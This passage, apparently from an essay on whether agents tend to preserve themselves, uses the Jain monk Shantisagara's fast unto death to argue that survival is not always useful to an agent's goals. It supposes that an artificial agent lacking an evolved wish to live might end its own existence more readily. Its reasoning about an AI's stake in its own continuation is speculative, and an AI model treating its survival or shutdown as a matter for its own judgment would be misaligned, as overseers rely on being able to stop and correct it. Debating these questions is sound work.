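He can expect this partly because of evolution. Natural selection has given humans a wish to live for its own sake, and fasting doesn't remove it. So when people cling to life, as the Tibetan monastics did, we can't conclude that they find survival useful for their other goals. If someone gives up life despite this wish, that is somewhat stronger evidence that survival had stopped serving his goal. An artificial agent might not have the wish, so with the same rule to keep and the same risk of breaking it, it might end its existence more readily than a Jain does, and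 without the help of forty-eight attendants.

Shantisagara's fast is relevant to predicting what agents will do even if there is no soul and no karma and he gave up years of life for nothing, because people act on what they believe. Any prediction that agents will try to survive has to allow for agents with false beliefs about what survival is worth.

The mistake matters more to the question of whether survival was useful to him, but it doesn't rescue the general claim. If karma doesn't exist, Shantisagara could not have reduced it by either living or dying, so survival was useless for that goal. If he ultimately wanted to do good, he might have achieved more by living and preaching, and his belief misled him about the means.

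Part of Shantisagara's reason for fasting didn't depend on the soul. He could no longer see where he was walking, so he was likely to tread on living creatures. Someone who didn't believe in karma could care about that as much as he did, but would probably have sat still and let others bring food. Shantisagara was a monk whose rules restricted how he could eat, and he believed that breaking them would harm his soul.
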